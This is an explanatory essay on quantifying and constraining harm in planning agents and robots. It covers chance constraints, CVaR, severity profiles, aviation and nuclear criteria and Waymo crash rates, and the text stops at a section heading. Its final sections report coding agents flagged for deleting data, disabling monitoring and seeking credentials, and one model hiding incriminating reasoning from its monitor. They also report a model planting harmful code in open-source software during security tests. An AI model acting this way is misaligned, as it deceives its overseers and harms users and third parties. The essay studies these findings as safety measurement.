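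4. Mix the last policy that was too risky with the last one that was safe enough, so that the overall probability of a violation is exactly Δ.

Schmid and colleagues prove that the optimum never requires more than two deterministic policies. When it requires two, the agent picks one at random before the mission and follows it to the end. Each policy is a point on a graph of task cost against safety, and mixing two policies gives any point on the line between them. The best achievable combination always lies on such a line or at one of its ends. In the earlier delivery example, the robot again chooses the shortcut a quarter of the time when the probability of a serious event is limited to 0.5%.

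Schmid and colleagues compared their exact method with the one based on Boole's bound by simulating a vehicle that steers across a map with a forbidden area. When they adjusted both methods so that the vehicle stayed safe in 90% of runs, the average task cost was 7,260 with the exact method and 7,580 with the bound. On another map, where the positions with the lowest task cost were in the forbidden area, the costs were 4,122 and 5,822 at a required safety probability of 60%. The gap was widest at a required probability of 10%, where the costs were 1,522 and 4,113.

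No designer would accept a 90% chance of harm, and Schmid and colleagues point out that the bound becomes exact as safety approaches 100%. The absolute difference between the bound and the true risk does shrink to zero, but the bound can still be many times the true risk. If violations come in runs of ten and the limit is 0.1%, a planner that uses the bound must keep the true risk to 0.01%.

The bound can also lead a planner to choose the riskier of two policies. Schmid and colleagues imagine a three-step mission in which one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step, and another has a 20% chance of becoming unsafe at the last. If the early violation lasts for all three steps, the total expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so at equal task cost the planner picks the second policy, which is twice as likely to fail, however large λ is.

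### Execution risk when the agent cannot see everything

An agent that sees only part of the state may not know whether it is safe now, let alone whether it will be safe later. It can still plan with its execution risk, which is the probability that the current state or any future state is unsafe, given its belief b and its policy. The execution risk satisfies

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ P(o | b, safe now) × er(b_o)

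Here r(b) is the probability that the agent is in an unsafe state now, the sum is over the possible next observations o, and b_o is the belief after observing o. Everything after the first term assumes the current state is safe, so the formula counts each mission at most once.

Suppose a robot near a blind corner has a 0.5% chance of having already touched someone. If it hasn't, its camera will next show a clear view with probability 0.9 and an obscured one with probability 0.1. Carrying on has an execution risk of 0.2% after a clear view and 5% after an obscured one. If the robot always carries on, its total execution risk is 0.005 + 0.995 × (0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 1.18%. If it stops whenever the view is obscured, and stopping is harmless, the total falls to about 0.68%. Only the second plan meets a limit of 1%.

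The formula also saves computation. None of its terms can be negative, so a planner can discard a plan as soon as the terms for the branches it has examined add up to more than the limit.

### What the agent does after a violation

A weakness of joint chance constraints is that they give the agent no reason to avoid further violations after the first one in a mission. Once the memory bit has switched, the probability of a violation in that mission is 1 whatever the agent does. In the simulation, the vehicle left the forbidden area as fast as it could under the policy based on Boole's bound, but under the exact policy of Schmid and colleagues it kept driving through the area if that had a lower cost.

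The results can be much worse when one constraint covers harms of different severity. If each harmful mission under policy A involved one minor event and then a catastrophe, instead of four minor events, the probability of any harm would still be 0.2.

The agent may also plan to cause harm in situations where avoiding it would lose a lot of reward. Suppose that the limit on the probability of injury is 1% per mission, and that in exactly 1% of missions a robot finds its corridor blocked by a crowd. It can wait and lose 50 points of reward, or push through and certainly injure someone. If the rest of the mission carries no risk, the best policy is to push through every time. This policy meets the 1% limit on average, but the limit does not protect the people in the blocked corridor.

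Penalising every unsafe step gives the agent a reason to return to safety after its first violation, but Schmid and colleagues show that it can also create odd incentives. They simulated a fishery that aims to maximise its catch over 100 steps while keeping the fish stock above a critical level with a probability of 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. The exact policy for this constraint fished harder early on and, if the stock collapsed, caught whatever was left. The policy with a penalty per step protected the stock until near the end and then destroyed it, because few steps remained in which penalties could build up. Schmid and colleagues conclude that a joint chance constraint suits tasks that restart from the same state each time and in which the constraint no longer matters once the agent has broken it. The second condition might hold if the violation is a crash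 that destroys a drone, but not if it is a scuffed wall.

A better remedy is to keep penalising the agent for as long as it keeps causing harm. The designer can keep the joint constraint and add a limit on expected damage, which counts every injury, including those after the first. For the fishery, the designer could assign a value to the final stock, so that destroying it at the last minute would bring a large penalty. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) addresses the blocked corridor more directly by applying the limit on risk in every state. The agent takes the best-performing action that meets this limit or, if none does, the least risky one, so in the corridor it would have to wait.

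### When failing is cheap

A planner that minimises average cost can favour failure when failing early costs less than reaching the goal. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, Symposium on Combinatorial Search, 2026) gives an example with two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal, at a cost of 20. The risky one reaches it only 40% of the time, at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails early, at a cost of 5 plus a penalty of 10. Its average cost is 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 15 = 19, so the planner takes the risky route, even though it reaches the goal less often and costs more when it does. A chance constraint limits how often the agent can fail, but within that limit, failing early can still lower the average cost.

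Roche and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the operator sets a minimum probability of success and the planner minimises the average cost of successful runs only. The best policy may then depend on how much cost the agent has already incurred. For example, the agent may try a safe but unreliable action several times before it switches to a risky one. If costs are whole numbers and have an upper limit, the best policy is again a mixture of at most two deterministic policies, both of which depend on the accumulated cost.

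Roche and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated problems, in which a vehicle might run out of spare tyres or a current might carry the agent towards a waterfall. They compared it with a planner that maximises the probability of success before it considers cost. Averaged over 20 safety thresholds, the new method reduced the cost of successful runs by 10% to 23% in the tyre problems and 23% to 50% in the river problems. Much of this reduction comes from accepting more failures, since some of the thresholds were very low. They also acknowledge that neither of the two methods used for comparison was designed to minimise this cost.

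Ignoring the cost of failed runs can give the agent a reason to crash. In their algorithm, a run that reaches the goal scores its total cost minus a number Λ, a run that fails scores 0, and lower scores are better. If Λ is 30, a slow run that would reach the goal at a cost of 35 scores 5, which is worse than the 0 for a crash. The agent can then improve its score by crashing late in a slow run, although the minimum probability of success limits how often it can do so. That may be tolerable for a drone over an empty field, but the planner also needs a separate cost for harm where a crash could hurt someone.

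### The severity of harm, value at risk and CVaR

A limit on the probability of harm treats a scuffed wall and a death alike if both count as harm. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to using them where outcomes vary in cost, because a chance constraint ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

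One solution is to set a separate limit for each class of harm, like the separate budgets in a CMDP. Suppose the limits are 25% of missions for harm of any severity, 0.5% for serious or worse harm, and 0.001% for catastrophes. Policies A and B meet all three limits, but policy C exceeds the last. If each class also has its own memory bit, scuffing a wall no longer frees the agent from the limit on catastrophes.

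Another reply is to measure the costs in the worst cases. Let Z be the total safety cost of a mission. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that missions exceed with a probability of at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

Requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ d is the same as requiring P(Z > d) ≤ α, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint and also ignores how far the cost exceeds d. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose cost is 1, 2 or 3 with one whose cost is 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20% in each case. At a level of 30%, VaR is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimises VaR chooses the second, despite its 20% chance of a cost of ten billion.

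Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases. For policy A, all missions in the worst 1% have a cost of 4, so the CVaR is 4. For policy B, the worst 1% consists of the 0.4% of missions with a cost of 100 and another 0.6% with no cost, so the CVaR is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The same calculation for policy C gives 0.005 × 10,000 = 50.

| Policy | Probability of any harm | VaR, worst 1% | CVaR, worst 1% |
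|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0.004 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0.00005 | 0 | 50 |

CVaR reverses the ranking given by the probability of harm. VaR is the same for B and C, because harm under either policy occurs in fewer than one mission in 100. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also switched its market risk guidelines from VaR to CVaR.

CVaR still depends on the cost scale. Policies B and C cause harm in fewer than 1% of missions, so their CVaR at this level is their expected cost multiplied by 100. Any objection to the last section's cost of 10,000 for a catastrophe therefore applies here too. The ranking of the policies also depends on α. Policy A has the highest CVaR of the three if α is above 12.5%, and the lowest if α is below 10%.

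### Axioms for risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone wanted a more principled way to choose among such measures. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs of operating it. The risk measure ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit for a random cost Z, which they assume is in money. They adapt six axioms from finance:

- Monotonicity: if Z is at most Z′ in every possible outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
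- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost c raises the deposit by c, so ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a number β ≥ 0 multiplies the deposit by β, as it would after a change of currency.
- Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so two robots together need no larger a deposit than they need separately.
- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the two sides of the subadditivity inequality are equal, since neither cost offsets the other.
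- Law invariance: two costs with the same probability distribution need the same deposit.

These axioms exclude some popular measures. Robotics researchers often use the mean plus a multiple of the variance, which violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with four equally likely outcomes, in which one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never has a higher cost than the second, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, because its costs are more spread out.

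VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose two independent robots each have a 0.8% chance of causing a serious event with a cost of 100. At the 1% level, each robot alone has a VaR of 0. Together they have about a 1.6% chance of causing at least one such event, so their joint VaR is 100. An operator could therefore make a dangerous fleet look safe by assessing each robot separately.

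CVaR, the expected cost and the worst possible cost all satisfy the six axioms, and every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. The axioms therefore exclude incoherent measures but do not determine how cautious a robot should be. They even allow the expected cost, which Majumdar and Pavone think has little justification in safety-critical work beyond its mathematical convenience.

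Subadditivity, which says only that combining two risks should not create extra risk, is the axiom most open to challenge. Majumdar and Pavone defend it by arguing that one robot can hedge against another's failure. They doubt that this makes sense for low-level control, such as a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it can't do the two tasks separately. The argument also fits money better than injuries. A deposit can pool the costs of two robots, but an uneventful mission by one does not compensate a person the other has hurt. This undermines the hedging argument more than the axiom, which would hold even if the two risks simply added up with no hedging.

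### Replanning during a mission

A joint chance constraint applies to the mission as seen from the start, but many agents replan as they go. The new plan may contradict the old one even if the original plan allowed for everything the agent has since learned. Suppose a robot is allowed to injure someone in at most 1% of missions. In 90% of missions it can take a lift, which is safe. In the other 10% the lift is broken and the robot must use the stairs, with an 8% chance of injuring someone. The plan to use the stairs when necessary has a total risk of 0.8%, which is within the limit. But when the robot finds the lift broken and applies the 1% limit again, the same plan now has a risk of 8%, so the robot turns back.

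Replanning can also make an agent less safe. If a robot replans at each of ten stages with a new 1% risk limit each time, its total risk may reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

An agent can keep to the original limit by tracking how much risk remains. If the whole mission has a limit of Δ and the first stage carries a risk of r, then once the first stage has gone well, the rest of the mission may carry a risk of up to (Δ − r)/(1 − r). When there are several branches, the agent must also remember how much risk the plan assigned to each. The robot at the broken lift would then use the stairs as planned. Whether it should depends on the purpose of the limit. An operator who cares about the total number of injuries can accept the stairs, but the people on them may reasonably object to an 8% risk.

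CVaR has a similar problem. Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which a plan is unacceptable at the start but would be acceptable after the first step, whatever happened in that step. In a version with simpler numbers, a mission has two equally likely branches. In one, the cost is always 10. In the other, it is 20 with a probability of one third and otherwise 0. If CVaR is the average cost of the worst two thirds of cases, it is 10 for each branch. At the start, the worst two thirds of cases are all those that cost 20 or 10, and their average is 12.5. With a limit of 11, the agent would reject the mission even though either branch would meet the limit.

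Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the risk measure one step at a time, starting from the last step. The agent calculates the CVaR of each branch and then the CVaR of those results. In this example, both branches have a value of 10, so the value at the start is also 10 and the inconsistency disappears. They admit that the result is harder to interpret, and it can be extremely cautious. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of entering a dangerous area and, once there, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a cost of 10,000. The ordinary CVaR for the worst 1% of missions is 100. The step-by-step value is 10,000, the same as if the catastrophe were certain.

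Applying a limit in every state, as Lee and colleagues do, can also stop a planner from settling on a policy. In their example, an agent loses a point for every move, so it does best by ending the run quickly. Going left usually ends the run immediately in failure. Going right more often leads to a second position, from which the agent may reach the goal or return to the start. The probability of failure is 89% if the agent always goes left and 59% if it always goes right. The limit is 85%, far too high for real use, but it makes the mechanism easy to see.

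Suppose that the current policy is always to go right. The planner considers going left once and then right on every later visit. This plan has a failure probability of 82%, so the planner switches to going left. But the new policy goes left every time, with a failure probability of 89%, so the planner switches back. It then finds the 82% plan again and repeats the cycle forever. Replanning can also cause an agent to exceed a limit that each of its plans meets. If the agent decided on each visit to go left only that time, every plan would be acceptable, but the agent would still fail in 89% of runs.

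Lee and colleagues stop the cycle with recursive constraints. The planner keeps the results of every earlier test, and an action that has failed one stays forbidden. After going left fails at 89%, the planner chooses to go right. Early risk estimates may be wrong and could permanently rule out good actions, so the full method first considers the risk of failure within one step, then within two, and so on. An action must meet the limit at every horizon.

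One test of this method used a small grid world where half of the agent's moves went in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 80%, an ordinary planner kept switching policies and sometimes classed a policy as safe when its true risk was above the limit. With recursive constraints, the planner settled on a stable policy and the violations disappeared.

This makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires. In the two-position example, it fails 59% of the time, although the limit allows 85%. If the agent chose at random before each run, as Schmid and colleagues describe, it could reach the limit by always going left in about 88% of runs. Lee and colleagues rule this out because they want a deterministic policy that people can explain, and because the probability of failure would exceed the limit in every run in which the agent went left.

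## How often harm occurs at each severity level

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that a risk analysis must answer three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* presents this definition alongside a simpler one that engineers often use, probability times consequence. Kaplan and Garrick object that the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Adding up the products for several scenarios gives the expected damage, which they consider only the mean of the risk.

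Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents in the United States, objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick answer by adding a category for everything the analysts have not thought of. They estimate its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. For very rare events, the estimate depends heavily on what the analysts assumed beforehand, because a few decades without an accident are compatible with many different frequencies.

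### Severity profiles and exceedance curves

A full list of scenarios is too long to compare at a glance, so assessors group harmful events into severity levels. A severity profile is the list of harm frequencies, one for each level, for a stated unit of exposure. If level 1 is the least severe and level K the most severe, the profile consists of f₁, f₂, …, f_K, where f_k is the expected number of events at level k. For 100,000 missions, the three policies in the running example have these profiles:

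| Policy | Minor | Serious | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An exceedance curve shows how often harm of at least a given severity occurs. Its value at level k is the sum of the frequencies from that level upwards:

G_k = f_k + f_{k+1} + … + f_K

Kaplan and Garrick build the same curve from their triplets by sorting the scenarios by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst. The curve never rises as severity increases. It starts at the frequency of any harm and reaches zero beyond the worst possible damage.

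| Policy | Any harm | Serious or worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No policy is best at every severity level. C causes the fewest harmful events, A is the only one that never causes serious harm or worse, and A and B are equally good at avoiding catastrophes. Every pair of curves crosses, and Kaplan and Garrick point out that when two curves cross, we cannot readily say which risk is greater. To rank the policies, someone would have to decide how much each level counts.

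The comparison is easy when the curves do not cross. Suppose a robot under policy B learns to slow down near people, and 300 of its 400 serious events become minor ones. Its severity profile now shows 300 minor events instead of none, which looks worse at that level. But the exceedance curve stays at 400 for any harm and falls from 400 to 100 for serious harm or worse, so anyone who thinks serious harm is worse than minor harm will prefer the new behaviour.

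Some harms differ in kind as well as degree. For two kinds of damage, Kaplan and Garrick use a surface instead of a curve. Their example is a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel. The probability that at least one person receives the smallest radiation dose in their table is about 12 in a million. The probability that at least 1,000 people each receive a dose 1,000 times as large is about 2.6 in a million.

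A frequency counts every event, so it can exceed the probability of at least one event, as it does for policy A within a single mission. The gap grows with the number of missions. Over 1,000 independent missions, policy C causes 0.05 catastrophes on average and has a 4.9% chance of causing at least one, so the two figures are nearly equal. Policy B causes four serious events on average and has a 98% chance (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰) of causing at least one. Policy A is practically certain to cause harm over the same missions. The probabilities for A and B are therefore almost the same, although A causes 200 times as many events.

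### How assessors fix the levels

US police grade crash injuries on the KABCO scale, which runs from K for a death and A for an incapacitating injury down to O for no injury. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, combines the top two grades in its category "serious injury or worse". The category includes deaths because otherwise a system that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would appear to have become safer. Policy C is an extreme example because it causes only catastrophes and no serious events.

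Assessors can also define levels by physical damage, which is often easier to observe than injury. Waymo counts crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it estimates how much each collision changed a vehicle's speed. In 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the change was less than one mile per hour, which usually means dents and scratches. Damage and injury belong on separate scales because an airbag may deploy without anyone being hurt, and a car may kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag.

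The choice of the lowest severity level can matter more than any other choice, because minor events are the most common. Operators of automated cars in the United States must report crashes to the federal government even when the contact is slight, whereas human drivers rarely call the police about a scratch. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, reports that researchers judged only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies serious enough for a police report. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made the automated cars look more than four times as dangerous as the evidence warranted.

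Assessors must also choose whether to rate each event by its actual outcome or by its worst credible one. If a robot drops a heavy box where a child was standing a second earlier, the event is minor by its actual outcome but catastrophic by its worst credible one. Rating actual outcomes requires less judgement, but when severe harm is rare, the resulting profile depends heavily on luck. Rating worst credible outcomes lets assessors learn from near misses, but they may disagree about what is credible, and the profile no longer shows how often people suffered harm. Waymo's crash rates use actual outcomes, while aircraft designers have to use possible ones because they classify failures before any have happened.

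An event may also harm several people. A crash that kills one person and injures two could count as one fatal crash or as one death and two injuries. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions, inside or outside its vehicle. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a case from September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. Under Waymo's rule, this counts as a fatal crash involving its vehicle, whoever was to blame. The number of people hurt doesn't affect the classification, so a bus crash with thirty deaths would count the same as a crash with one. Waymo has little choice, since the federal reports give only the highest injury severity in each crash.

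The unit of counting must also match the exposure. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car also has a rate of one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. If an assessor compared that rate with the human drivers' one crash per 200 miles, the robotaxi would appear to crash twice as often. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

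### One budget per level

A planner can use a severity profile directly. For each level k, the designer defines a cost c_k(s, a), which is the expected number of events at that level when the agent takes action a in state s, and sets a budget d_k. The planner maximises expected reward as before, now subject to

E[c_k(s₁, a₁) + … + c_k(s_T, a_T)] ≤ d_k for every level k

This is still a CMDP, so linear programming solves it.

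In the earlier delivery example, the long route earned 6 points and harmed nobody, while the shortcut earned 10 points with a 2% chance of a serious event. Suppose the robot can also take an alley that earns 8 points, with a 20% chance of a minor event, scuffing a wall. If the budgets are 0.1 minor events and 0.005 serious events per mission, the robot can take the alley in half of its missions and the shortcut in a quarter. That uses up both budgets, so it must take the long route in the remaining quarter. Its expected reward is 8 points per mission.

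On the running example's cost scale, the two budgets add up to 0.1 × 1 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.6. A planner with a single budget of 0.6 would choose the alley in 78% of missions, the shortcut in 22% and never the long route, for an expected reward of 8.44. Compared with the plan under separate budgets, it would cause 56% more minor events and 11% fewer serious ones. Separate budgets rule out this trade, even though many people would welcome it.

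The best policy here mixes three routes because there are two budgets. In general, K budgets may require mixing up to K + 1 deterministic policies when the planner has to meet all K limits exactly.

Budgets work better when each covers harm at a given level or above. Suppose a planner has used up a budget that covers only serious events, but not its budget for catastrophes. It could then accept a plan in which a collision kills someone, but not the same plan if the collision breaks someone's leg instead. If the first budget covers serious harm or worse, a death counts against both budgets.

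### Limits that tighten with severity

Most sets of limits allow severe harm less often than mild harm. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed such a limit for nuclear reactors. He plotted the permitted frequency of accidental releases of radioactive iodine against their size. The line had a slope of −1.5 on logarithmic axes, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. A slope of −1 would have required it to be only ten times as rare, keeping frequency multiplied by size constant. With the steeper slope, a large release at its permitted frequency adds less to the average amount released than a small one at its own limit.

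Aviation regulators use classes instead of a continuous line. Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large aeroplanes, classifies each failure condition by its effect on the aeroplane and the people in it. Apart from failures with no effect on safety, the classes are:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
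|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | may exceed 1 in 100,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | many deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each step in severity above major failures. The limit for catastrophic failures comes from an older accident record, in which serious accidents occurred about once per million flight hours and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aeroplanes to have at most one system-caused accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which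 gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aeroplane. An aeroplane with 1,000 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still crash ten times as often as the regulators intended. If missions lasted an hour, policy C would cause catastrophes 50,000 times as often as the limit for one condition allows. Test flights cannot confirm a probability of one in a billion, so certification relies on engineering analysis. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure seems. This offers some protection against errors in the calculated probabilities.

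### The dispute over criterion lines

When the harm is death, analysts often draw the exceedance curve as an FN curve, which gives the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A regulator can draw a criterion line on the same graph and reject any system whose curve rises above it at any point. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) used decision theory to argue that such lines can lead to inconsistent decisions.

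A version of the problem arises in the running example. Suppose the limits per 100,000 missions are 50,000 harmful events of any kind, 100 that are serious or worse and one catastrophe. All three policies fail, because A causes 80,000 events, B causes 400 serious ones and C causes five catastrophes. But if the operator picks a policy at random for each mission, with probabilities of 60% for A and 20% each for B and C, the expected totals are 48,081 events, 81 that are serious or worse and one catastrophe. The mixture meets all three limits, although none of the policies does so alone. This conflicts with expected utility theory, which implies that if each policy is worse than not operating at all, a random choice among them is too.

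Under a criterion line, a lower risk can also fail while a higher one passes, because a curve that rises above the line at any point fails, however low it is elsewhere. A policy with 49,000 harmful events, of which 99 are serious or worse and an average of 0.9 are catastrophic, would meet all three limits. Its expected cost on the running example's scale is 0.68 per mission, whereas Policy C fails with an expected cost of 0.5. Evans and Verlander recommended that decision-makers compare expected disutility instead, which means weighting each size of accident and averaging.

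Defenders of the lines can reply that this comparison assumes weights that people disagree about. A regulator who can't get agreement on how many injuries are as bad as a death may still get agreement on a maximum frequency of deaths. The lottery also looks less strange when applied to a fleet of robots. If 600 robots follow policy A, 200 follow B and 200 follow C, the total harm they cause is within each limit, and total harm may be what the regulator cares about.

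That reply works only if the limits apply to the whole fleet. If they apply to each robot, all 1,000 fail, because each follows a policy that exceeds one of the limits. Regulators often treat a criterion line as a preliminary test and then ask whether the operator could reasonably reduce the risk further. The line then does not have to rank the systems that pass it, which avoids much of the objection. Kaplan and Garrick would go further, since they hold that a risk is acceptable only as part of the option with the best combination of cost, benefit and risk. In their view, even a tiny risk is unacceptable if people could get the same benefit more safely.

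### Robotaxi crashes by severity

Waymo's crash data are one of the most detailed severity profiles available for any planning agent. They cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States up to June 2026. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, set out the method in a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The current rates, in crashed vehicles per million miles, are:

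| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The two injury rows are points on an exceedance curve, and Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate at both. On these figures, Waymo is safer however minor injuries are weighed against serious ones. The curve has no point for deaths, which Waymo does not report separately because it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference from human drivers. Even its serious-injury rate is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than the benchmark, which implies about three of its own against 58 for human drivers.

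Waymo has had so few serious crashes that three more would double its rate, although the reduction would fall only from 95% to about 90%. The rate is therefore sensitive to how crashes are classified. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it reports an alleged serious injury or death to the federal government and the police report confirms it. If Waymo cannot obtain the police report in time, it records the severity as unknown.

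In the any-injury comparison, Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so Waymo's vehicles would still have had fewer injury crashes over these miles.

An IIHS study of an earlier period provides some independent support. Its researchers found 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure, but that the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. An average over several cities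 can therefore hide one where the agent does no better than people.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's vehicles with all human drivers. That group includes drunk and distracted people and those in old cars, so they say the comparison may largely show the value of modern sensors and automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that all drivers are the right comparison because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its vehicles had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models. That result is evidence against newer cars explaining the difference, but it does not separate sober and attentive drivers from the rest.

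In the same article, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. A severity profile includes only the harms on its list, so a profile of injuries would omit a blocked street where nobody was hurt. If a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, any resulting death would also be missing from a profile of crashes.

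### Misbehaviour flags in simulated coding tasks

For software agents, assessors have begun to publish profiles based on behaviour instead of injuries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the preceding conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn, in which it could use tools. A language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor then read each model's reasoning and actions and assigned a severity from 0 to 4.

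At level 3, a model does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that the monitor judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan, one that conflicts with what the people in charge want.

| Severity of flag | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
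| Level 1 or 2 | 13.62% of tasks | 19.46% of tasks |
| Level 3 or higher | 34 flags (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 |

Astra has the lower frequency in both rows where the models differ, so these two curves do not cross either. Astra did have more flags for searching for credentials, which the totals do not show. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the result as roughly half as many higher-severity flags. That ratio would be the same if the counts were 3,400 and 7,300, so readers also need the frequencies to know how often an agent misbehaves.

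The tools were simulated, so the flagged actions caused no real harm, and the monitor may have flagged harmless behaviour or missed harmful behaviour. The levels also differ from those in the Waymo data, because the step from 3 to 4 depends on the apparent plan behind an action rather than the damage it does. An agent that carelessly wiped a company's only copy of its records could remain at level 3, while a small act of sabotage within a larger scheme would reach level 4. The scale therefore cannot be used to measure how often catastrophic losses occur.

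The monitor can read the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there and better able to control what it wrote. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect behaviour that was harder to detect. Astra also showed awareness that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This exclusion accounts only for awareness that the models put into words.

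OpenAI tested the simulation's realism by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the real trajectory from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose Astra's simulated trajectory 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart, so the simulation seems fairly realistic, at least to another language model. However, each model produced only one final turn after an existing conversation, so the 0.063% is a rate per turn. A mission with many turns would give the agent more opportunities to misbehave, and its earlier mistakes could affect later turns.

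The frequencies also depend on the mixture of tasks. OpenAI regards them as evidence more about its internal use of the model than about use by customers, who may set different work. Harder or more tempting tasks can produce very different results. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise, such as planting harmful code in open-source software, in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

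## Severity weights and what they decide

When two exceedance curves cross, nobody can say which agent is safer without deciding how much each severity level counts. A severity weight expresses that decision as a number. If a minor event has a weight of 1 and a serious event a weight of 100, one serious event counts as much as 100 minor ones. The severity-weighted harm frequency multiplies the frequency at each level by its weight and adds up the results:

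W = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking. Doubling every weight doubles every total and leaves the order unchanged.

### The same number as the expected cost

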